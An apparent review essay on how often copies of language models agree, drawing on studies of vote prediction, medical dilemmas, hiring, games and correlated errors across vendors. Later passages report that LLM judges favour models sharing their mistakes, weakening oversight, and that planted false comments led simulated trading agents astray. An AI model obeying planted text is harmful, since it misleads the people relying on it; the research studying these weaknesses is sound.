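*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) had two models predict how real survey respondents voted in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, based on profiles that included age, gender, race, education and ideology. Each election had between 1,978 and 5,141 respondents, and each model made five separate predictions per respondent at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did so for 84% to 90%.

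Those rates imply that, averaged over the profiles, about 10 to 40 of 10,000 copies of Claude would vote against the majority of copies, as would about 200 to 850 of 10,000 copies of Llama. If a model typically had only a 0.9 probability of giving its most likely prediction, all five runs would agree for only 59% of respondents.

Such agreement can be appropriate. If a profile describes a very conservative voter, it is strong evidence about the vote, and a good forecaster would give the same answer each time. Both models predicted individual votes in 2020 with about 85% accuracy. But their mistakes repeated as consistently as their correct answers. In all three elections, Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points below what the men had reported. For both models, taking the majority answer over five runs did not produce a statistically significant change in the largest errors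 for racial and ethnic groups, as expected when most runs make the same error about the same voter.

Qi and colleagues also tested Claude in a case where its copies had no good reason to agree. They gave it a voter profile that stated only one attribute, such as gender, and repeated the request 20 times for each group, alternating the order of the candidates. In reality, some men and some women voted for each party, so copies that reflected the evidence would also give mixed answers. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times for every group, and its predicted gap between men and women was 18 times the real one. Llama's answers varied more, but its gap was still about 12 times the real one, and it declined to answer half of the requests.

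These predictions resemble actions because they are choices between two options, but the model is guessing what somebody else did. A copy that had to vote or spend money on its own behalf might behave differently.

### Medical recommendations without a right answer

In clinical dilemmas, the model comes closer to making a decision of its own. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two recommendations that are medically reasonable but favour different values. In one case, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient against their will and letting them leave. Two physicians reviewed every case, and 25 others made a recommendation in each. The researchers put each case to twelve models ten times at temperature 1, in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient. The models answered in free text,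 and a separate model identified the recommendation in each answer.

The physicians disagreed a great deal. Their median entropy across cases was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had more than 70% support. By contrast, 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, meaning that all ten recommendations in the median case were identical. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases.

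When a model's choices varied between samples, the variation did not tend to fall on the cases that divided the physicians. The average correlation between the models' variation and the physicians' disagreement was −0.005. The written answers often acknowledged the values on both sides, so someone reading a single reply could easily think the recommendation was a close call. But the study measured actions, and on most of these dilemmas a model's choice of action was nearly fixed. Different models favoured different values, but it remains unclear how far combining models from several vendors would restore the physicians' range of choices.

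Ten identical answers are weaker evidence about any one case than they look. If each copy gives an answer with probability θ, a run of n identical answers occurs with probability θⁿ. The lowest θ for which such a run would still turn up 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/n):

| Identical answers in a row | Lowest plausible θ | Possible dissenters among 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 4,500 |
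| 10 | 0.74 | 2,600 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 600 |

Even if a model answered a dilemma the same way in all ten samples, a quarter of a large population of instances could still give a different answer. This cannot be typical, because many more of the 50 cases would then have shown mixed answers. But for a specific important decision, such as whether to refuse a certain treatment, an operator would need far more than ten samples.

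Medical questions with right answers give similar figures, but they are weaker evidence about open choices because a model that keeps answering correctly also keeps giving the same answer. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) ran examination questions and diagnostic cases three times each. GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning never changed its answer to a valid examination question. On 52 diagnostic cases, it changed its answer in 6, or in 4 without reasoning, while the small open model Gemma 4 12B changed its answer in 26. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found three-run agreement between 92.3% and 100% on about 1,270 questions. Several of the systems with perfect agreement also gave each option exactly the same probability in every run. They were apparently repeating a calculation, so their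 agreement is not evidence about the effect of random draws.

### Hiring, where the cut-off matters

How often copies agree also depends on the rule that turns a model's output into an action. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, built 600 pairs of résumés and job postings, and ran the borderline pairs three times with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the simpler procedure, the model read both documents in one call and scored the fit from the employer's and the candidate's points of view. The application went to human review if the average score was at least 0.75. In the other, agents for the employer and the candidate exchanged messages, usually over about eight model calls, and fixed rules then turned their scores into a decision.

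An application is mixed if it passed in some of the three runs and failed in others. Two of the three pairs of runs disagree on each mixed application, so the rate at which two runs disagree is two-thirds of the share of mixed applications. ρ is 1 minus that rate divided by 2s(1−s), where s is the overall pass rate. For GPT-5.5 with the lower cut-off, for example, two runs disagree 5.2% of the time and 2s(1−s) is 38.7%, so ρ is about 0.86. The table covers the 191 borderline applications that both procedures evaluated.

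| Procedure | Model | Pass rate | Mixed applications | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, cut-off 0.75 | GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 2 | 0.92 |
| One call, cut-off 0.59 | GPT-5.5 | 26.2% | 15 | 0.86 |
| Two agents | GPT-5.5 | 26.2% | 28 | 0.75 |
| One call, cut-off 0.75 | Opus 4.7 | 6.5% | 5 | 0.86 |
| One call, cut-off 0.575 | Opus 4.7 | 17.8% | 14 | 0.83 |
| Two agents | Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 21 | 0.73 |

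With the cut-off at 0.75, nearly every borderline application failed, and its score could vary between runs without reaching the cut-off. Gao and Jiang then applied lower cut-offs to the same stored scores, chosen to pass about as many applications as the two agents did. More scores lay close to these cut-offs, and the number of mixed applications rose from 2 to 15 for GPT-5.5, although the model's randomness had not changed. An employer can therefore make screening more consistent or more varied just by moving the cut-off.

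The two-agent procedure produced mixed results even more often, which suggests that a longer exchange lets early differences carry through to the decision. But it also differs from the single call in its rules and in what each agent can read, and with similar pass rates the difference in mixed results is not statistically conclusive for either model. Even with two agents, 85% of the applications had the same result in all three runs with GPT-5.5 and 89% with Opus 4.7. A ρ of 0.73 means that any number of copies is equivalent to at most about 1.4 independent ones. These values describe résumés written to be borderline. Adding applicants who clearly qualify or clearly don't would raise ρ.

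### Agents that filed different orders

The strongest contrary result also comes from medicine. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look up a patient's record and then order tests, medication or referrals. The study ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the exact orders the agents tried to file. It measures action more literally than the other studies here, because two runs count as the same only if they send the same orders to the same part of the record system.

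At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B filed an order in at least one of its five runs on 43 of the tasks, and on each of those 43, the runs did not all file the same set of orders. Two runs of the same task differed 78% of the time. On 26 of the tasks, some runs filed an order and others filed none. The smaller Qwen3-4B filed an order on 20 tasks and varied on 10 of them, with two runs differing 29% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 reduced the variation, but runs still differed on 11 of 21 tasks for Llama and 3 of 20 for Qwen.

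The same Llama model, also at temperature 0.7, gave identical answers across five runs for at least 84% of Qi and colleagues' voters. A vote is one word, whereas an order takes several steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way. Much of the variation in the orders was error. Some orders went to an address that the record system would have rejected, and others were lost after the agent formatted them badly and failed to recover. Llama passed 18% of its runs and Qwen 30%. The medical content of the orders differed between runs in 28 of Llama's 43 tasks and in none of Qwen's. Llama's runs recorded different doses, values or tests, although the comparison would also count two equivalent codes for the same test as a difference.

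Both models are small, and Bellibatlu and colleagues had compressed them further to run on local hardware, so the rates probably overstate how much a leading model would vary. Still, they are evidence that sampling can make copies take different actions with real consequences. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, so a hospital that looked only at the marks would not have learned that its agents were filing different orders for the same patient.

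## Whether copies can differ when they are rewarded for it

Most of the requests in these studies gave copies no reason to give different answers. Anti-coordination games provide a reason, because a player scores only by choosing something different from the other players. If copies can use their separate random draws to make different choices, they should do well in these games.

### How often two copies match

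Suppose two copies each choose A with probability p and B otherwise. They both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1−p)², so

P(match) = p² + (1−p)²

If two copies independently choose between two options, each picking the first with probability p, they match 50% of the time at p = 0.5, 82% at p = 0.9 and 96% at p = 0.98. With n options, the matching probability is one divided by the effective number of answers, which is at most n, so the probability cannot fall below 1/n.

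Two copies with identical prompts sample from the same distribution, so with two options they match at least half the time on average, whatever the temperature. Larger groups are even less likely to all choose differently. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that N copies sampling from one distribution over K options all choose different ones with probability at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N−1)/K). For example, five copies that must fill five different jobs succeed in a single attempt at most 3.8% of the time.

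*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a way to exceed the 50% limit in the XOR game, which requires players to act differently. Each player draws a string of random bits and shows it to the others in one round of communication. The strings are probably all different, so the players can sort them and take roles in that order, using the bits as labels. A label such as a player number can make copies act differently every time, whereas independent draws do so only some of the time, so an experiment has to distinguish the two.

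### Naming a city that another copy won't name

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name an item from each of 12 categories, such as cities, colors and months. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In the second, the models were told they would be rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, and in the third, for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per condition, and 301 people answered the same questions for a possible bonus of one dollar.

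| Two answers from | No reward for matching or differing | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Rewarding copies for differing reduced the share of pairs that gave the same answer from 58% to 27%, but copies still matched almost seven times as often as people. Pairs of different models, which are a closer comparison for pairs of different people, matched only twice as often as people.

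The models also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-R1 matched itself 11% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, while Gemma 3 27B matched itself 93% of the time and gave fewer than two different answers per question in 50 attempts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

Most models seem to have understood the task. In their written reasoning, they usually looked for an obscure answer that another player would be unlikely to give. But copies with the same weights tend to find the same obscure answer. When a model was told that the other player was an identical copy, the model mentioned randomization more often in its reasoning, but the matching rate fell by only two percentage points.

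Ballestero and colleagues also tested whether the models could vary their answers. They told 14 of them to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then pick one uniformly at random. Two copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the ordinary game. The models therefore had some ability to randomize that they did not use when the game rewarded it. Their picks were still far from uniform, since uniform draws from lists of 100 would match at most 1% of the time. Raising the temperature to its maximum also lowered the matching rate, but people still did better.

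Similarity helps copies when they are trying to make the same choice, and the higher temperature made them worse at it. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, likewise found that models are much better at settling on the same answer when they all come from one family.

### Labels that break the tie

Some copies do choose differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from about 53,000 one-shot games with 13 models. Each copy was told that the others were running the same model, and the copies could not communicate. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a simple anti-coordination game, the equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is for each to choose at random with equal odds. A score of 0 means the copies did as well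 as that equilibrium, +1 is the best joint outcome, and −1 is the worst.

Anti-coordination was the hardest of the two-player games. Three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5. If copies get 1 point for differing and 0 for matching, a score of −0.5 with two actions means they matched 75% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI hosts, scored at least 0.86, which means matching at most 7% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well.

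Independent sampling can't explain such a high score, so something in the prompts must have distinguished the copies. Copies with identical prompts choose the same action at least half the time, so their average score in this game cannot exceed 0. This limit applies even though each copy reported probabilities for its actions instead of a single choice, because those reports are also independent draws from one distribution.

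The player number probably let the copies choose different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so a model could reason that Player 1 should take the first action and Player 2 the second. They write in their discussion that the copies had no player index to break the tie, which is hard to reconcile with this set-up or with the scores. They did not run the games without the player numbers, so their results alone cannot show whether the numbers made the difference.

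Yuan and colleagues did run that comparison, in a different task. Two agents using the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to collect eight items. If both chose the same item, neither got it and the step was wasted. Their instructions told them to work out a division of labor from what they could both see, and then take the part that matched their role. The table shows how often they collected everything:

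| Temperature | Identical prompts | Labels "A0" and "A1" | Labels "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

One small difference between the prompts made the agents' choices differ far more than any temperature did. Randomness can sometimes substitute for such a distinction, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that it never does. If each agent picked evenly among the remaining items, the two would choose different items with probability 7/8 when eight items are left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They would finish without a collision only 27% of the time, but the budget allows six wasted steps, so they would finish within it about 98% of the time. Sampling failed here because the model's choices were far from even. The instructions probably made this worse by encouraging both agents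 to derive the same order of items.

Agents also need a rule for using their labels. When agents had the Leader and Follower labels but only a general instruction to reason and take the most useful action, they succeeded 40.7% of the time at temperature 0.7. Someone must also assign the labels, which is easy for two robots in one room, but copies working for thousands of unconnected customers have no common numbering.

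### Sharing limited capacity

When many agents draw on one resource, as with chargers on a transformer, they need to avoid too many acting at once, but they don't all need to act differently. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a limited supply. With four agents and two units, agents that each request with probability one half overload the system in 5 of the 16 possible cases (31.25%). Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller models 53.8%.

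These agents did worse than coin flips, but that doesn't prove their choices were correlated, because four independent agents that each request 74% of the time would also cause an overload in about 72.5% of rounds. Personality prompts strongly affected how often agents made requests. In groups of three sharing one unit, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system 89% of the time, while agents told to be cautious did so 25% of the time, about the same as calibrated random agents. Mori and Johnson also warn that the comparison between larger and smaller models is uncertain, because the runs may have differed in the agents' personalities and in how software added randomness.

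*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measured the correlation directly using the *minority game*, in which an odd number of players each choose side A or B in every round. Players on the smaller side gain a point and the others lose one. Some of the 11 agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw which side had won the last three rounds.

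Chong and colleagues first worked out when a stronger model should stop being an advantage. Suppose agents with the smaller model lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and agents with the stronger model choose the opposite side with probability q. If a share f of all agents uses the stronger model, the two groups pull the total in opposite directions, and the pulls balance when

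2ε(1−f) = (2q−1)f

Solving for f gives the threshold share:

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

The stronger model's agents tend to be in the minority and win when they make up less than this share of the group, but they become the majority when they make up more. The experiment gave ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, so the threshold is 0.14, between one and two agents out of 11.

In a second condition, every prompt also included a private random number between 0 and 1, which the agent could use in any way or ignore. In the table, the advantage is the stronger model's average score per round minus the smaller model's, and the correlation is between agents that use the stronger model.

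| Agents with the stronger model | Share | Advantage | Advantage with random number | Correlation | Correlation with random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | −0.04 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Without the random number, a single agent with the stronger model had a small advantage, but this disappeared when two or three agents used the model and became a clear loss when six did. If those six had split between the sides as well as possible, they would have come out ahead by about 0.36 points per round.

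The correlations are modest compared with those for hiring decisions, but they were large enough to increase the agents' losses. When all 11 agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.16. This gives a design effect of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, and the variance of the total was in fact about 2.6 times what independent coin flips would produce. Each agent lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 if all 11 had flipped coins.

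This small pilot used one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per condition. The 95% range for the predicted threshold is 0.07 to 0.25. The reversal also does not show that the stronger model predicted the other agents' choices better, because six of 11 agents that all follow the same rule will be in the majority, whatever the rule is.

### When the action follows the random number

The private random number lowered the correlation at two of the three shares where Chong and colleagues could measure it, but did not restore a clear advantage at any of them. The smaller loss with six agents comes from a single run. An agent could have chosen independently of the others by playing A whenever its number was below 0.5. The stronger model's choices matched that rule 58% of the time, against 50% by chance, so only about a sixth of them appear to have followed it. The smaller model's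 agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the rule only 52% of the time. The longer prompt may therefore have caused part of the drop in correlation by changing how the models reasoned.

Other models followed a private random number perfectly in a different game. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four agents decided separately whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share that took part and a target of one third. When each agent received a private random number, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part if the number was below one third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers.

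The prompts probably explain much of the difference. A target of one third and a number between 0 and 1 suggest an obvious rule, whereas the minority game has no stated target, and Chong and colleagues told the agent that it could ignore the number. The two experiments also used different models.

The same habit of turning a number into a decision can lead copies to make the same choice. In another condition, Ezaki and colleagues gave agents a random identifier, a long string of digits and letters like those software attaches to records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they read it as a number between 0 and 1 and took part if it was below one third. When each agent had its own identifier, groups did about as well as they would have with independent draws. When the whole group shared one identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared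 with about 20% expected from independent choices. The average loss rose to about 0.2, nearly four times the 0.056 expected from independent draws and higher than the 0.111 that results when nobody takes part.

Telling agents to choose at random, independently of the others, did not solve this. When agents shared an identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with 18% and 40% expected. Giving agents different identifiers did not always work either. Some common identifiers begin with their creation time, so those created together start with the same digits. With these identifiers, more than 90% of agents took part instead of a third.

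Models can also use a source of randomness badly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Without a randomization tool, the models nearly always played the same action, and they usually chose the likelier action even when told which probabilities to use. With the tool, every model closely followed the probabilities it was given, but the tool did not ensure that the models chose the right probabilities themselves. An opponent who learns one copy's habits could also exploit other copies with similar prompts.

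*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) let agents decide whether and how to use randomness. Each agent sat on a grid, took one of three roles and tried to differ from its six neighbours. It could roll a die, choose the odds, and ignore the result. Such a group can get stuck in an arrangement that still contains conflicts but no single change improves, and a random move can free it. In such arrangements, Claude Opus 5.5 rolled the die and moved in 21 of 96 queries. Three other models almost never did, and no model moved without the die.

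Software in a smart charger applies a random delay before current flows, so the delay is not optional. An operator of language model agents can similarly have a program draw a random number and carry out the corresponding action, so that a model's tendency to favour heads no longer affects the choice.

A program can also change a decision after the model has made it. In some of Mori and Johnson's runs, software reversed an agent's final choice 15% of the time. They report that this kept decisions more varied than sampling at a temperature of 0.7 did. If two copies each choose a given action 98% of the time, such reversals lower that rate to about 84%, and the chance that the copies match falls from 96% to 73%.

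Adding more randomness leaves less of the decision to the model. In Chong and colleagues' formula, the stronger model's agents keep an advantage at a share of 0.55 only if a coin flip replaces more than about 86% of their choices.

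## Correlated errors across models and vendors

If copies of one model agree too often, an operator can use models from several vendors instead. Different models have different weights, so they can assign different probabilities to the same options. In open-ended writing, switching models adds more variety than sampling one model again. For decisions, using several models helps only if they make mistakes on different cases.

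*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of sampling from the effect of switching models. Teams of small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities. When members of a team answered the same question, their deviations from the average answer had correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, close to the zero expected from independent sampling. But the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. Averaging many samples removed the error specific to each sample but left error that other models mostly shared.

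### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in over 350 models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. This keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both answer correctly.

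| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance rates assume that a model is equally likely to pick any wrong option when it errs. HELM's questions have three wrong options, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

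More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, a regression predicts that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average. Sharing a company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared base architecture 8.

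Different vendors may sell the same underlying model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Such close agreement suggests a common origin, and buying both models would have given a customer almost no variety.

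The chance rate is too low a baseline if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of errors on each HELM question fall on one tempting option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities would give the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost exactly the observed rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

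Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models look more correlated. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and all the models give the true answer to those 30. Two strong models that are both wrong on 20 other questions, and agree on a third of them, would appear to share a wrong answer on 73% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two weak models that are both wrong on 300 other questions, and also agree on a third of them, the figure is 39%. Nobody has shown how much of the trend on the leaderboards comes from this. In the Fermi study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the key, and removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

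Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. In a simulated market, each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed the applicants that model ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent, although some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs.

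Firms sometimes got better results from less varied models. When each firm could hire only one person, firms that used the latest model from each company hired better applicants than firms that chose models at random, even though the latest models were more alike. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

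### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the models' probabilities as well as their final answers. Their measure is called *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that one random sample from each model gives the same answer, averaged over all questions. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives this probability for a single question.

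The chance agreement uses p₁ and p₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With k options per question,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)/(k−1)

For two models with p = 0.8 and four options, this is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the models actually match 75% of the time, κ is (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models match as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative κ means they match less often.

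Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows what a model produces. Switching to a different internal architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to restore variety.

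### Judges that share the mistakes they mark

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and shared errors distort the grades. Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 15. If the judge marks an answer as correct whenever it matches its own, the weaker model gets credit for those 55 questions, plus every question on which the two give the same wrong answer. At HELM's chance rate of one third, they would give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 15, for a total score of 60, which happens to be the weaker model's true score. At the observed rate of 60%, they would do so on 9, for a total of 64.

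Kim and colleagues found this inflation for every judge they tested on HELM. It was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

A judge model from a different company can still be biased towards a model that makes similar mistakes to its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

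A panel of judges might be expected to cancel out such biases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test, MNLI, had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at an average of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

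9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses:

| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

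The main runs used temperature zero, so the correlation contains almost no sampling noise. Raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes on MNLI at 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51 they also chose the same wrong label, so unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives several reasons why agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy, including shared biases, memorized shortcuts and a preference for options in certain positions.

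Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same family correlated only about 0.05 more than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

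### Correlated forecasts and trades

High correlations between errors can also come from how researchers calculate them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes, at a temperature of 0.1. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

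Both errors in each pair subtract the same outcome, which creates a correlation even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters make random guesses that are unrelated to each other and to the events. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and this variance appears in both sets of errors. If v is the variance of each forecaster's guesses,

correlation of errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + v)

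Guesses with a standard deviation of 0.3 produce a correlation of 0.74, and those with a standard deviation of 0.15 produce 0.92. The observed 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason similarly. The human figures come from other research, and a fair comparison would apply the same formula to people's forecasts of the same events. The résumé study has a milder version of this problem because it subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings.

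Spiro's evidence of a shared bias is more convincing. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias does not seem to have spread to experienced human forecasters after ChatGPT launched, although the test could have missed a modest effect.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most extreme correlation. It recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, their errors correlated at 0.96, making them equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters. But in about 96% of those cases, all three recommended buying. Models that always output "buy" are all right when the stock rises and all wrong when it falls, so their errors correlate perfectly even if they reached the recommendation for unrelated reasons. Cohen's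 kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for how often each model outputs "buy" and "sell", was much lower, at 0.64.

The sample also leaves out disagreements between "buy" and "hold", because Zhang does not count "hold" as a call. Although 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, hardly any of them are among the 189 cases in which all three models made a call. The study shows that the three vendors' models shared a strong leaning towards buying, which could matter a great deal if many investors followed them. But the figure of 0.96 is weak evidence about whether the models reasoned alike about individual stocks.

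### Capable models in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide how much to trade in each of 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five samples from each model for each scenario. To remove some of what the models had in common, they subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap predicted, then correlated what was left across the 21 pairs of models.

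Pairs of models with higher average capability had higher correlations, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Together, these two factors explained 47% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by users' preferences in Chatbot Arena, and 58% when it was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test. A single model's remaining trades had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would lower this only to 0.010, so the effective number of models cannot exceed about two.

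The researchers averaged five samples, which removed most of the sampling noise, so the correlation reflects what each model tends to do. Individual trades would correlate less than these averages because each trade includes more independent noise. But that noise averages out in a large population, as it does among copies of one model, so it would not lower the floor of 0.010.

Ross and colleagues infer that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlation, but their evidence is weak. They list two models from each of four companies, so at most four pairs shared a provider, too few to detect a moderate effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Kim and colleagues studied far more models and did find that a shared company raises correlation. The finding that capability matters is better supported because it also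 appears in both leaderboard studies.

The remaining trades may not be mistakes either. The researchers subtracted only the response to the price gap, so two capable models that reacted sensibly to the same analyst's opinion would raise the correlation. A weak model that misread the opinion would lower it.

In a separate simulation, the same kind of agreement made the market price more accurate. Ross and colleagues mixed copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random, while the share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of language models among the traders increased. The models received a useful signal of that value, and they all traded towards it.

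The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25–30%. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment measures obedience to a shared instruction as well as shared judgement. Each simulation used copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a mix of models from different vendors would have resisted the comments.

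### What a mix of vendors adds

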